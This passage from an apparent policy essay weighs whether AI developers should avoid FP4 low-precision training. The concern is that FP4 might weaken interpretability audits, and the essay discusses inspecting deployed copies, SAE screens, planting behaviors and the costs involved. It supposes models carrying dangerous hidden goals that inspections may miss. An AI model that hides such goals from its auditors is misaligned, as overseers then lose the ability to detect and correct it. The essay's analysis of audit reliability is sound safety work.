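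In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that it is premature to talk about auditing safety claims while companies don't make standardized claims that others can verify or refute. A statement about number formats avoids part of this problem, because an evaluator with access to the code can check it. What the format means for safety would still be a matter of judgment.

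Inspecting the deployed copy protects against better-documented problems than a ban on FP4 training does. For example, rounding can damage weak features and bring back unlearned knowledge. The main drawback is that engineers must either give the inspection tools access to the serving software or reproduce its rounding exactly.

A new audit after every format change adds little work when a developer trains a new model, because researchers have to train new SAEs for it anyway. It adds more work if a developer converts an existing model from FP8 to FP4, or changes the format of a cache, after the researchers have finished. Repeating several person-weeks of work for every such change could discourage useful improvements.

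A quick screen would reduce the number of full audits, because the developer would do one only if the screen found a clear change. The developer would list the features that the safety case relies on, then run the same text through the old and new copies of the model. A frozen SAE would show which features had changed, as in Duan's experiment, but the text would need many passages that activate the rare features on the list.

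To learn how many problems they missed in the screen or a full audit, researchers have to plant behaviors in a model trained in the new format.

### Should developers avoid FP4 until there is better evidence?

The best argument for a temporary ban is that delaying it could make it more expensive. Chips that add FP4 still support longer formats, so a developer that has bought them can still train in FP8. But with each new chip, training in FP8 instead of FP4 may give up more speed. Under the simple speed model and loss gap used earlier, training in FP8 takes about 6 percent more chip time than training in NVFP4 on a GB200. If the GB300 improved only FP4, training in FP8 would take about 14 percent more chip time on that chip.

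Models also inherit features from their predecessors, as Nemotron 3.5 Super did from NVIDIA's earlier NVFP4 models. If FP4 turned out to make features harder to interpret, a developer might have to go back several generations to find an unaffected model to start from.

The evidence could also arrive too late. At least one frontier developer will probably have pretrained a flagship model mostly in FP4 by the end of 2028, and no one appears to have started the twin-model experiment that could show whether this affects interpretability.

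An overhead of 6 percent isn't prohibitive either. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, so developers sometimes accept such delays.

Nobody has yet shown that FP4 training makes models harder to inspect. Other design choices, such as attention type and weight sparsity, have had large measured effects on circuit size. Regulators who wanted to make models easier to interpret would have more reason to start with those choices than with number formats.

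A ban on FP4 training could widen the gap between the inspected and deployed copies. Developers would still want to serve models in 4 bits, so they would train in FP8 or BF16 and round the model afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that this does more damage than rounding a model trained in fewer bits. To prevent this, a ban would also have to limit serving formats, which would make it far more expensive.

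Developers would probably do more good by spending the money on finding out whether FP4 training makes models harder to interpret. In a run of 10²⁶ operations, choosing FP8 over a good NVFP4 recipe takes about 1 million extra chip-hours. Pretraining ten small models for the twin experiment takes about 1,400. Training a new pair the size of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one in BF16 and one in NVFP4, would take about 280,000. The inspections would cost extra, and developers that save money with FP4 won't necessarily spend it on safety research. Attaching a condition to FP4 training, such as funding part of the experiment, would make that more likely.

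Rivals might not follow a voluntary ban. NVIDIA has already published large models trained in NVFP4, along with its recipe, and DeepSeek has built FP4 into the later stages of training. This objection is weaker against a limit that adds 6 percent to chip time than against staying in BF16, which adds about 40 percent. It would also matter less if the main developers agreed on the same limit, but their governments would need a way to check training formats in each other's data centers.

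A company might not keep a promise to use a set precision. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed one of a developer's risk thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. A limit on number formats would be especially easy to abandon, because its benefit is unproven and breaking it would immediately save chip time.

Safety cases can account for this uncertainty without a ban by giving less weight to evidence from methods that haven't been tested in the relevant format. If a developer wants to argue that an inspection would have found a dangerous goal in an FP4 model, it should first show how often the same methods find planted goals in other FP4 models. Until it does, it can still cite anything its researchers found, but their failure to find a dangerous goal should count for very little. This would give developers that rely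 on interpretability a strong reason to run the missing experiments, and would make little difference to those that rely mostly on other evidence.

Stronger limits would be justified if tests on twin models showed a clear drop in detection across several training seeds, for example from 80 to 60 percent of planted behaviors, and if better tools couldn't make up for it. A ban would still make sense only for models whose safety cases depend on finding such behaviors by examining the model's internals. If the drop disappeared when training used FP4 only in the forward pass, or kept a few more layers in BF16, a rule could require that change instead of banning the format.
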